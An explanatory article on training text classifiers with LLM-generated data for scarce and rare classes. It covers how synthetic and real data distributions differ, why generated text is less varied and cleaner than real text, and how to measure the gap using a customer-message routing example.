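# Synthetic training data for scarce and rare classes: how it differs from real data and how to select it

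## What synthetic training data is and what the distribution gap means

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a review, or the reason for a customer's message. The model that does this, the classifier, normally learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. Where these are scarce, developers can also train it on synthetic data, which are texts that a large language model (the generator) writes to fit a given label. The classifier is usually much smaller than the generator. Once in use, it has to label texts written by people, which differ from the generator's texts in content, style and labelling. Because of this difference, called the distribution gap, a classifier can do well on synthetic texts and badly on real ones.

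### The recipe

In *ZeroGen*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) used the simplest form of the method, with no hand-labelled training data. They picked a label at random, with every label equally likely, and wrote it into a prompt. For a positive film review, the prompt was "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" followed by an opening quotation mark. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued the text until it closed the quotation, and the continuation went into the training set with the label "positive". They then trained DistilBERT, a compact model with 66 million parameters, on 200,000 such texts and tested it on real data.

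On IMDb film reviews, the model trained on synthetic data reached 84.3% accuracy, against 87.2% for the same model trained on 25,000 human-labelled reviews. The gap was far larger on QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question (71.2% against 88.1%). On RTE, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another and there are only 2,500 human-labelled examples, synthetic data did slightly better (59.9% against 58.1%), though neither figure is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the size of the human-labelled set.

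The idea is older than ZeroGen. In *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the earlier GPT-2 model on as few as five real examples per class and generated ten times as many sentences as they needed. They also trained a classifier on the real examples and kept the sentences whose labels it confirmed with the most confidence. With five examples per class, this method raised the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained classifier, from 53.3% to 75.7% on a set of airline queries, but by only 4 and 1.4 points on two other datasets. ZeroGen, in 2022, used neither real examples nor fine-tuning. In *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Generation*, Guo and Chen (2024) listed eight such methods and named the "distribution disparity between real and synthetic data" as a primary challenge in applying them where labels are scarce. Researchers still use this approach with larger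 generators. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3 70B write 200 texts per label in 11 languages, with ten real examples in the prompt. On average, smaller models needed only 50 synthetic texts to classify better than the generator. However, adding more synthetic texts stopped helping sooner than adding more human-labelled ones, which the researchers attributed to the synthetic texts being less diverse and informative.

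### Few labels and rare labels

Two kinds of scarcity lead people to use synthetic data. The first is the low-resource task, which has few real labelled examples overall. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to unusual domains and tasks in English as well as to small languages, and it considers separately how much unlabelled text and how much auxiliary data are available. The survey found no agreed threshold. Researchers have called a task low-resource with a couple of thousand labelled words in grammatical tagging and with 350,000 training examples in text generation, so it is better to treat the term as a spectrum.

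A long-tailed task has a few common classes and many rare ones. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) define long-tailed data as a special case of class imbalance in which the small classes are numerous and together matter a great deal, but note that many people use "long-tailed" and "imbalanced" interchangeably. "Low-resource" describes how many labels there are, while "long-tailed" describes how those labels are distributed across classes. A bank with two million labelled messages can have a long-tailed task, and a start-up with twenty messages in each of two classes has a low-resource task that is not long-tailed.

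The two often occur together. For example, a firm that wants to route customer messages might have 300 labelled ones, randomly sampled from those it receives. It then uses a generator to produce 1,000 messages per class, which form its candidate pool.

| Class | Real messages | Share of real | Synthetic candidates | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 180 | 60% | 1,000 | 25% |
| Delivery | 90 | 30% | 1,000 | 25% |
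| Refund dispute | 24 | 8% | 1,000 | 25% |
| Account takeover | 6 | 2% | 1,000 | 25% |

Four classes are too few to form a long tail in the strict sense, but the firm faces the same difficulty because it has only six examples of the class in which a mistake may harm a customer the most.

Accuracy can hide poor performance on the takeover class. A classifier that files all six takeover messages under billing but gets the other 294 of the 300 messages right is 98% accurate. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of messages assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of messages belonging to the class that the classifier finds). Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes, so the six takeover messages count as much as the 180 billing messages. This classifier's macro F1 is about 0.75, because one of its four F1 scores is zero.

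### Two distributions

Let P(x, y) be the real distribution, the probability that the next message to arrive has text x and belongs to class y. Let Q(x, y) be the synthetic distribution, the probability that the generator produces text x under label y. *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that Q depends on the instructions and examples in the prompt as well as on the model. A firm that rewrites its prompt therefore gets a new Q.

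Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a single example this is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label; it is small when the classifier is confident and right. Over N synthetic examples, training minimises the average, and as N grows the law of large numbers takes over:

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) → E_Q[−log p(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss under Q, which does not depend on P. Another ten thousand synthetic messages would therefore reduce the sampling error but not the gap between P and Q. The classifier that minimises this loss reproduces Q(y | x), the generator's way of matching labels to texts, including its mistakes.

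How much the distribution gap matters depends on the task. Kuo and colleagues tested a classifier on three benchmarks. On financial sentiment and paraphrase detection, it did worse when trained on more than 3,000 synthetic examples than when trained on 200 to 400 real ones. On the third, irony in tweets, the synthetic data helped.

### Three places where the gap can sit

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y). P and Q can differ in the inputs, P(x), which is usually called covariate shift; in the labels given the inputs, P(y | x), called concept shift; or in the class proportions, P(y), called prior probability shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines all three.

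Differences in the inputs are the easiest to see. Generated text tends to be clean and coherent, so a classifier trained on little else may struggle with typos and slang, according to the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025). *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) measured input differences in a related task, removing names and other identifiers from veterinary records. The synthetic notes were much shorter than the real ones, even though the prompts controlled for length. They also never repeated an identifier within a note, as real notes fairly often do. Every synthetic note with an identifier contained a person's name, while about a quarter of the real notes with identifiers had only other kinds, such as dates or organisations.

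A synthetic example is mislabelled when the generator writes text that does not fit the label in the prompt. Ye and colleagues estimated how often this happens by running a strong classifier, trained on human-labelled data, over their synthetic sets. With a common sampling setting, the classifier's predictions matched the labels for 85% of the film reviews and 64% of the QNLI pairs, compared with 92% and 93% on the human-labelled sets. Some of the difference may come from the classifier's own errors on unfamiliar text. When the generator always chose the likeliest next word, the match rate on the film reviews rose to 99.7%, but the reviews became near-copies of one another.

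Finally, the designer chooses the class proportions. ZeroGen draws every label equally often. The firm in the example also asked for equal numbers, so account takeover makes up 25% of its pool, compared with 2% of its real messages.

These parts are not independent. Suppose the message "You charged me for the thing I sent back" is equally typical of billing messages and of refund disputes. Billing is 7.5 times as common among the real messages, so under P the message is probably about billing. The two classes are equally common in the pool, so under Q the two labels are equally likely. P(y | x) has changed even though the texts within each class are the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise notes that a single change can count as both prior probability shift and covariate shift unless one adds a further condition. The split helps diagnose what went wrong, but the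 three amounts do not simply add up to the whole gap.

### Wrong proportions and missing regions

The more important distinction when selecting synthetic examples is between kinds of text that the pool contains in the wrong amounts and kinds that it lacks entirely.

Wrong amounts can be corrected by weighting the examples. If each synthetic takeover message counts for 0.08 of its normal weight in the loss, and the firm adjusts the other classes in the same way, the weighted pool matches the real class shares, though the firm may not want the real shares when a class is rare. Weighting also works within a class, for example when late fees come up in a third of real billing messages but only a tenth of synthetic ones. In general, the correction uses the importance weight, which is an example's probability under P divided by its probability under Q.

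That ratio is defined only where its denominator is above zero. For example, some victims of account takeover may never mention a break-in and write only that their password has stopped working or that a parcel they did not order is on its way. If the generator wrote no messages like these, weighting or filtering the pool cannot add them, so the firm has to change the prompt or collect more real messages.

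Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove theorems about this gap for two-class problems, assuming that real and synthetic data share the same labelling rule. They divide the real distribution into a part the generator covers and a part it misses. On the covered part, the usual guarantees of learning theory hold as long as the ratio of P to Q does not grow too large. On the missed part, there is no guarantee without further assumptions. Two classifiers that agree on every text the generator can produce get the same score on any synthetic data, even if one is right about all the missed texts and the other is wrong about all of them.

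To show that this can happen in practice, they deliberately built a worst-case image classifier using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs. Its error was at most 0.5% on the synthetic images and 99.25% on the real ones. Among image classifiers they trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones.

A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely words, so Q may be above zero almost everywhere. But a kind of message that the generator produces once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly be missing from a pool of 1,000, and selection can only choose from that pool.

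Texts that are covered but wrongly labelled need yet another remedy. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) study language models that stand in for consumers in surveys. They distinguish a panel with the wrong people in it ("wrong WHO") from one whose people give the wrong answers ("wrong WHAT"). If the panel has too many young city dwellers, reweighting can help, provided that everyone else is represented at all. If the simulated young city dwellers are keener to buy than real ones, only answers from real people can correct the error, because reweighting the groups doesn't change their answers. Similarly, in classification, changing how much each kind of text counts doesn't correct wrong labels within that kind.

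### A bound on the real error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the result that most later theory starts from. For two classes, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

real error ≤ synthetic error + divergence + λ

The theorem applies to any source of training data and any target; here the source is Q and the target is P. The divergence term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the type in use, between how often the two disagree on real texts and how often they disagree on synthetic texts. It is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the HΔH-divergence, and one can estimate it without labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of real and synthetic error that any single classifier of that type can reach. It will be large when the generator and the real customers mean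 different things by "refund dispute". No classifier then does well on both kinds of text, so low synthetic error is no reason to expect low real error.

In an invented example with a synthetic error of 4%, a divergence of 25 points and a λ of 6%, the real error is at most 35%, though it may be far lower. λ cannot be estimated without labelled data from both the real and synthetic distributions. Later researchers extended the theory to more than two classes and replaced λ with a term for the difference in labelling. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this newer term is flawed because Q(y | x) has no definite value where the generator produces no texts, so its difference from P(y | x) there can be anything. They instead pair real examples with synthetic ones, mostly near neighbours, and compare the labels within each pair.

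Missing regions also affect Ben-David and colleagues' bound, through the divergence. If the classifiers are flexible enough, some pair of them disagrees on exactly the texts that the generator never writes. The pair never disagrees on synthetic data, but on real data its disagreement rate equals the share of texts that the generator misses, so the divergence is at least that large. This is a useful warning for common kinds of text but a weak one for rare classes, because the bound concerns the average error over all messages. Even if the generator missed every kind of takeover message that real customers send, that would account for only two percentage points of divergence, and getting all of those messages wrong would add only two points to a classifier's real error.

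## Why generated examples differ from real ones

A synthetic message can differ from real ones for several reasons. The prompt may leave too much unspecified, the sampling settings may discard unlikely words, and the tuning that turned a raw language model into an assistant may have narrowed its style. The generator may also apply a label differently from the people who use it, or lack knowledge of the subject. Most experiments change only one of these factors, so their measured effects can't simply be added up.

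### Prompts that name only a label

A prompt such as "write a billing complaint" specifies only the class. The generator fills in the product, the customer's mood and the length, and tends to use the same common options each time. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for New York Times articles on 26 topics with prompts that named only the topic. Their location classifier placed 68% of the articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. Real Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so these figures alone don't prove that the generated articles differ from real ones. The tennis articles are better evidence, because the real ones were set in North America much more often than in Oceania and the generated ones showed the opposite pattern.

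The generated texts were also repetitive. Pairs of generated Reddit posts from the same class had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (identical texts score 1), compared with 0.26 for pairs of real posts.

To widen the range, Yu and colleagues varied the prompt, using a method they call AttrPrompt. ChatGPT proposed attributes that matter for each dataset, such as subtopic, writing style, length and location, and possible values for each. The researchers chose among these, and each prompt then combined values at random. For example, ChatGPT might have to write a 30–80 word article on the federal budget that covers defence spending, is set in North America and reads like investigative journalism. The average similarity of Reddit posts within a class fell to 0.47. BERT classifiers trained on the new texts also labelled real texts more accurately, though training on the same number of real examples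 worked better still.

| Dataset | Classes | Label-only prompts | Attribute prompts | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 26 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 23 | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 45 | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| StackExchange questions | 50 | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

With 5% of the generation budget, attribute prompts matched label-only prompts. But a narrow subtopic can fit more than one class. The effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, for example, is a subtopic of "economy" but fits "international business" just as well. Yu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT check each subtopic against the five most similar classes and dropped the ambiguous ones, which raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 61.7% to 66.1%. AttrPrompt adds missing kinds of text, but not in realistic proportions. Random attribute values give each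 continent a roughly equal share of the articles, unlike in real news.

Including real examples in the prompt (demonstrations) is another way to widen the range. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate training data for ten tasks, with and without a few randomly drawn real examples in the prompt for each text. The examples raised the macro F1 of BERT classifiers by 10.6 points on average. But they were drawn from a tenth of each real training set, so they varied from prompt to prompt. A firm with only six takeover messages would have to keep reusing the same six.

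Other results with demonstrations are mixed. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) found that fresh random demonstrations made GPT-4o's emails somewhat less alike (average similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.51) but its maths problems slightly more alike. The choice of demonstrations may matter. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) picks each new group of demonstrations from the part of the real data that differs most from what the generator has already seen. With large enough groups, this covered the real data faster than random choice.

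### Sampling settings that remove unlikely words

A language model generates text by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then drawing one. Two settings change the draw. Temperature T replaces each probability pᵢ by pᵢ^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T below 1 favours the likely tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.

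Suppose the generator is writing a takeover message and has reached the gap in "Someone has ___ my account". The probabilities here are invented.

| Word | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hacked | 62% | 87.8% | 67.4% |
| accessed | 20% | 9.1% | 21.7% |
| stolen | 10% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| hijacked | 5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| nicked | 3% | 0.2% | 0% |

Of a thousand messages with this sentence, about 30 should contain "nicked". At temperature 0.5, about two do. With top-p at 0.9, none do, however many messages the firm generates, because the three most likely words already have a combined probability of 92%. If the model's probabilities match those of real customers, an importance weight of about 15 would correct the temperature effect, though the correction would rest on about two messages. Weighting can't correct the top-p effect because there are no "nicked"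 messages to weight.

Sampling at a high temperature and without truncation can make generated texts more varied, but a high temperature raises the probability of every unlikely word, including the wrong ones. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 with GPT-3 on eight classification tasks. It also tested logit suppression, which lowers the probability of words that the generator has already used often. Both higher temperatures and logit suppression made the texts more varied, but they also produced more texts that did not match their labels. On balance, each method raised the accuracy of the trained classifier, but using both together gave hardly any further gain.

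In two other studies, temperature made little difference. When Yu and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 2.0 for their label-only news prompts, accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.6%, while attribute prompts reached 81.3% at 1.0. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) tested adding synthetic student answers to real ones at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1. Gains were steadier at the lower temperatures, while those at the higher temperatures varied more and appeared later. The best result, at 0.5, raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.744 to 0.774, which was probably within the noise.

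Temperature has little effect when a model has put most of its probability on a few answers. According to the LessWrong post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 answers "Wednesday" about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to draw values from a stated uniform or Gaussian distribution and varied temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely words). At every setting, even a temperature of 10, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the values came from the requested distribution.

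### Tuning that favours typical answers

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example responses and then usually training it to produce responses that people prefer. The assistant's outputs are often less varied than the base model's, which is known as mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people who rate the responses. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward that a response y to a prompt x earns in training is

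r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where u is the response's true usefulness, π₀ is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. (A noise term is left out.) To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, so a difference in correctness could not explain why raters found one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities, and both figures were far from zero statistically.

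Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible model under that objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When many responses are equally useful, as with different ways to report a stolen account, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π₀^γ. Since γ is above 1, probability shifts toward the responses that were already likely. A γ of 2 affects whole responses the way a temperature of 0.5 affects single words in the table above. Doubling the temperature afterwards wouldn't exactly undo this, because temperature acts on one word at a time.

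The derivation shows that a preference for typical text is enough to narrow a model's output, but not how much of the narrowing it causes. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by one 70-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses and 10.8% after preference training. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred before preference training, so typicality bias in the preference data can't explain that part.

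Zhu and colleagues had a base version and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B write 500 posts for a dataset of 20 internet newsgroups, and let the model choose the newsgroup each time. The tuned version produced posts for 14 of the 20 newsgroups and the base version for 19, even though the base version ran at a lower temperature, which usually reduces variety. But base models follow instructions poorly and their texts contain more errors, so the BARE method has the base model write a draft and a tuned model correct it. A small model fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems made this way solved 29.8% of a set of school problems, compared with 17.8% when the tuned model alone had written the training problems.

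Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs only a prompt. The user asks for, say, five responses with their probabilities, and may add that each probability should be below 0.10. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one joke, but gives something closer to the spread it learned as a base model when asked for a distribution of jokes. In creative writing, the method's output was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from direct requests.

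The paper tested synthetic data on competition maths, not classification. It fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 synthetic problems and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks and two generators. Problems requested one at a time lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%. Requesting them in lists of five raised it to 34.3%, and also asking for probabilities raised it to 36.1%. So more than half of the gain over single requests came from asking for a list.

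A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found even less benefit from the probabilities. It tested how many valid answers models could name to simple questions. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when simply asked for all the answers in one list, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. With the rest of the prompt held fixed, adding the request for probabilities raised coverage in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in one. A firm can therefore start with lists and add probabilities if they help on its own task.

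Nor is too little variety the only possible error. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide:

C(π) = Σ π(a)²

For the five words in the table, the collision probability C is 0.44 under the model's own probabilities and 0.78 at temperature 0.5. The second is about 1.8 times the first, and a ratio of 1 would mean the right amount of variety. On survey questions, three of four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 relative to human respondents. On programming tasks, which were measured by similarity instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some wrote more varied programs than people do. Fine-tuning on enough human responses brought the ratios close to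 1, whether they started above or below it. This is expected in theory because fine-tuning reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's, and the difference in collision probability can't exceed the square root of that divergence.

Rare classes have too few real examples for fine-tuning to produce the right distribution. A firm with six takeover messages, for instance, can't get there by fine-tuning. A ratio of 1 also shows only that the generated messages vary as much as customers' messages do. They could still be about the wrong things.

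### Text that is too clean

Real customers misspell words, break off mid-sentence and use slang. Ren and colleagues report that generated text fails to cover such "imperfect" features, though they do not count them. They also found that film reviews generated from a prompt containing only the label used about 1,000 different words, compared with 13,000 in real reviews.

Sampling settings and preference tuning both tend to make generated text cleaner than real text. "Account" can be misspelled in many ways, but each is improbable, so top-p sampling tends to discard them all. Raters who like fluent text are also unlikely to reward misspellings. Prompting for more variety does not necessarily make the style more realistic. When Zhang and colleagues simulated people being asked for a donation, verbalized sampling brought the donations and the range of wording closer to those of real people, but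 the sentences remained more complex than real ones.

A language model asked to judge quality may rate generated texts above real ones. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated text among three real ones and asked it to pick the text of lowest quality. Random guessing would miss the generated text 75% of the time. On some datasets GPT-4o missed it more often, so it tended to rate real texts as worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that real data include unusual entries, which the judge takes for fakes, while generated texts follow the most common patterns. A firm that filters its pool with such a judge risks discarding the messages most like those its customers write.

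It is better to ask the generator for the flaws found in real text. For app store search queries, Ren and colleagues first identified how people type, including typos and fragments of app names, and then gave these patterns to the generator. For customer messages, the equivalent would be to give it an attribute such as "typed in a hurry on a phone", along with unedited real messages.

### Labels that people would dispute

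A generator asked for a sarcastic headline writes one that fits its own pattern of sarcasm, and the headline enters the training set labeled as sarcastic even if readers would disagree. To study how this depends on the task, Li and colleagues ranked ten classification tasks by objectivity, using 540 pairwise comparisons by 54 crowd workers. They then trained BERT on 3,000 synthetic texts per label, generated without real examples, and compared it with BERT trained on an equal amount of real data.

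The difference was small on the more objective tasks. Models trained on synthetic data reached a macro F1 of 93.8% for spam and 89.3% for news topics, compared with 97.2% and 95.3% for models trained on real data. The gap was much larger for sarcasm (51.1% against 89.9%) and humour (56.0% against 97.0%), and it averaged 27.4 points across the six most subjective tasks. Adding real examples to the prompt raised the humour score to 86.9%, recovering most of the loss, but raised the sarcasm score only to 63.6%.

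Subjectivity may not be the whole explanation. On the subjective tasks, the synthetic texts also fell further short of real ones in diversity, so narrow texts and wrong labels could each account for part of the loss. Crowd workers labelling the humour texts agreed with each other barely more often than chance, yet a classifier trained on real data scored 97%. It had presumably learned regularities in how the dataset's makers collected and labelled the texts, which a generator given only the word "humour" could not reproduce. Irony in tweets was an exception to the trend, as it was in Kuo and colleagues' work. With real examples in the prompt, synthetic data produced a better classifier than real data did (81.5% against 72.2%).

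GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but training data from smaller open models released in 2025 still works much less well than human-written data. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to generate film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Classifiers trained on these sentences reached 38% to 43% accuracy, against 58% with human-written data. On tweets that can carry several emotions at once, the overlap between predicted and true labels was 26% to 41%, against 59%. The prompts behind these figures included a few real examples. The synthetic sentences were mostly easier to learn than real ones. The study didn't test the largest models, which may follow fine distinctions between labels better.

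Any remedy for wrong labels must use the judgement of the people whose labels count. A prompt can define each class and show borderline cases, such as a message that mentions a refund but only asks when it will arrive. People can also correct labels after generation. Chung and colleagues simulated this using classifiers in place of human annotators. Replacing every wrong label raised accuracy by 14.4 points for the most diversified texts. When they corrected only 180 texts and used small models to extend the corrections to the rest, classifiers trained on the resulting data outperformed GPT-3's few-shot classification.

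### Subjects the generator knows little about

The last cause, the generator's lack of specialised knowledge, has the least direct evidence. On sentences from financial news, a classifier trained on Li and colleagues' synthetic data had a macro F1 of 48.2%, against 83.2% with real data. On most tasks, the classifier trained on synthetic data did better on texts whose labels people agreed about, but on financial news and political sarcasm it did badly whether or not people agreed. Li and colleagues conjecture that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough about these subjects to write useful examples, but they did not test this. Adding real examples to the prompt raised the financial score to 70.6%, which fits their explanation, though examples can also help by clarifying the labels.

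Newer generators have far more knowledge of finance than GPT-3.5 had. They are more likely to be weak in languages with little written text, where results vary, and on facts that were never public. No model can learn from the web what a firm calls its subscription plans, or that hundreds of customers reported their accounts had vanished after a fault in its app last spring. The firm can put such facts in the prompt by including product documents, a glossary or past messages. If neither the generator nor the firm has information on how customers describe a new kind of fraud, that information can only come from real messages.

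### How this differs from model collapse

People sometimes confuse the distribution gap with model collapse, which is also different from mode collapse. Model collapse occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Lago and colleagues describe these models as progressively losing the ability to represent low-probability events.

Rare kinds of message are more likely to disappear when models are repeatedly trained on other models' output. As a simplified example, suppose one kind of takeover message makes up 1% of real messages, and a model learns how common each kind is from a sample of 100. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of this kind, and if it contains none, the model never produces it. If each later model learns from 100 messages written by the one before it, the chance that the kind has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds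 and 73% after five. The kind can't come back once it is lost, because no later model sees an example.

A firm that generates a pool once and trains a classifier on it does not go through these rounds, because the classifier only assigns labels and writes no text for a later model to learn from. The single round still loses rare texts, and a low temperature or top-p sampling makes the loss worse than chance alone would. A firm can also create a loop unintentionally, for example by using generated messages as demonstrations for the next batch, as Chung and colleagues' procedure did, or by fine-tuning the generator on its own output. Keeping real messages in every round allows rare kinds that were lost to reappear.

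### What selection can and cannot repair

Selection can help only when the pool contains enough good examples of the right kind, so the amount of data needed depends on how often the generator produces them. At temperature 0.5, the firm in the example would have to generate almost 10,000 messages containing the sentence about a compromised account to get 20 that say "nicked". If the prompt asked for that word, or for informal British English, about 20 messages would be enough. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as the human datasets contained, partly because they removed so many near-duplicates.

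| Cause | What selection can do | What needs better generation or real data |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only prompts | Remove near-copies and give rarer kinds more weight | Kinds of message that the prompt never produced |
| Low temperature or top-p | Give surviving rare phrasings more weight | Phrasings that truncation removed |
| Tuning towards typical answers | Keep the less typical texts | Wider variety, from list prompts, base models or fine-tuning |
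| Text that is too clean | Keep the few messy texts, if the rule does not reward polish | Typos, fragments and slang in realistic amounts |
| Disputed labels | Drop texts whose labels look wrong | A shared definition of the class, or labels from people |
| Missing knowledge | Drop texts with recognisable errors | Facts and situations that the generator lacks |

Wrong labels are the most natural thing to filter out, but the person or model checking them has to apply the labels as the firm does. If the generator treats every late refund as a dispute and the firm does not, a second language model may well make the same mistake and approve the messages. Filtering also shrinks the training set, which may be why classifier accuracy hardly improved when Chung and colleagues removed texts that fitted none of the classes.

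## How to measure the gap with few real examples

The firm most needs to know how much worse a classifier labels real messages when it is trained on synthetic messages instead of real ones. It should measure this drop in performance directly, as far as its real examples allow, and then compare the synthetic and real texts to look for the cause. These comparisons are often easy to run, and some need no labels, but few reliably predict the drop.

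### Train on synthetic, test on real

To measure the loss, the firm trains one classifier on synthetic messages and another of the same kind on an equal number of real ones, then tests both on real messages not used in training. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports a similar comparison on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. RoBERTa, a pretrained classifier, correctly labelled 94.4% of held-out real articles after training on real data and 90.0% after training on synthetic data.

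With 300 labelled messages, the firm can use cross-validation. It splits them into five parts of 60, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Each real training set has 240 messages, so the matching synthetic set should also have 240, in the same proportions: 144 about billing, 72 about delivery, 19 refund disputes and 5 takeovers. Training on all 4,000 candidates would be a fair test of whether the pool is worth using, but it wouldn't measure the gap, because quantity and class balance would also affect the result.

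Results also vary from run to run, so *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained each classifier five times with different random seeds. The test labels should come from people, even if the training labels do not. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, uses another model to label the synthetic training texts but tests the resulting classifier on real texts with trusted labels. A message used as an example in the generator's prompt should not also appear in the test set, because the generator may copy it into the training data.

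We can learn little about the rarest class even from a careful comparison. If the classifier finds five of the six takeover messages, its recall is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 99.6%. Only more real examples can narrow that interval. Takeovers make up 2% of all messages, so finding 20 more by random sampling would mean labelling about 1,000 messages.

### Telling real from synthetic

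Next, the firm can train a classifier to predict whether a message is real or synthetic. It mixes equal numbers of each, trains on one part and tests on the rest. An accuracy *a* converts into a distance between 0 and 1:

distance = 2a − 1

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the synthetic messages as synthetic, but also 20% of the real ones. Its accuracy is 80%, and the distance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With unlimited data, the best classifier would give the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of texts. An actual classifier usually gives a smaller value. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is a similar quantity, restricted to sets of texts on which two classifiers disagree.

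According to *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, synthetic data are very realistic if a classifier has difficulty telling them from real data. That follows only if the classifier is good and has enough training examples, since one trained on a handful of messages would do poorly however unrealistic the synthetic messages were. Accuracy also varies by chance, and random guessing on a test set of 150 real and 150 synthetic messages would usually score between about 44% and 56%.

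If a classifier separates real from synthetic text almost perfectly, its accuracy is little help in choosing between synthetic pools. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate human answers from generated ones. When the training and test texts came from the same generator, the area under the ROC curve was 0.976 to 1 in the results it highlights, and it fell as low as 0.755 on text from another generator. A firm that gets 99% accuracy for each of three prompts knows that all three pools differ from real messages, but not which pool is best.

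Length or punctuation alone can produce such a result. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 ways of enlarging a training set on seven text datasets. Texts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote from only a class label were, on average, about two to four times as long as the real ones. A rule that labels every long text synthetic would do well on such data without using the content.

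The firm can check for this by training a classifier on only length and punctuation counts. If that classifier reaches 93% and the full classifier 95%, formatting may explain most of the distance. The firm can then repeat the test on messages of similar length, with punctuation removed, to see how much difference remains in the wording. Formatting differences can still be harmful. If only the synthetic takeover messages are long, a classifier trained on the pool may learn that long messages are takeovers.

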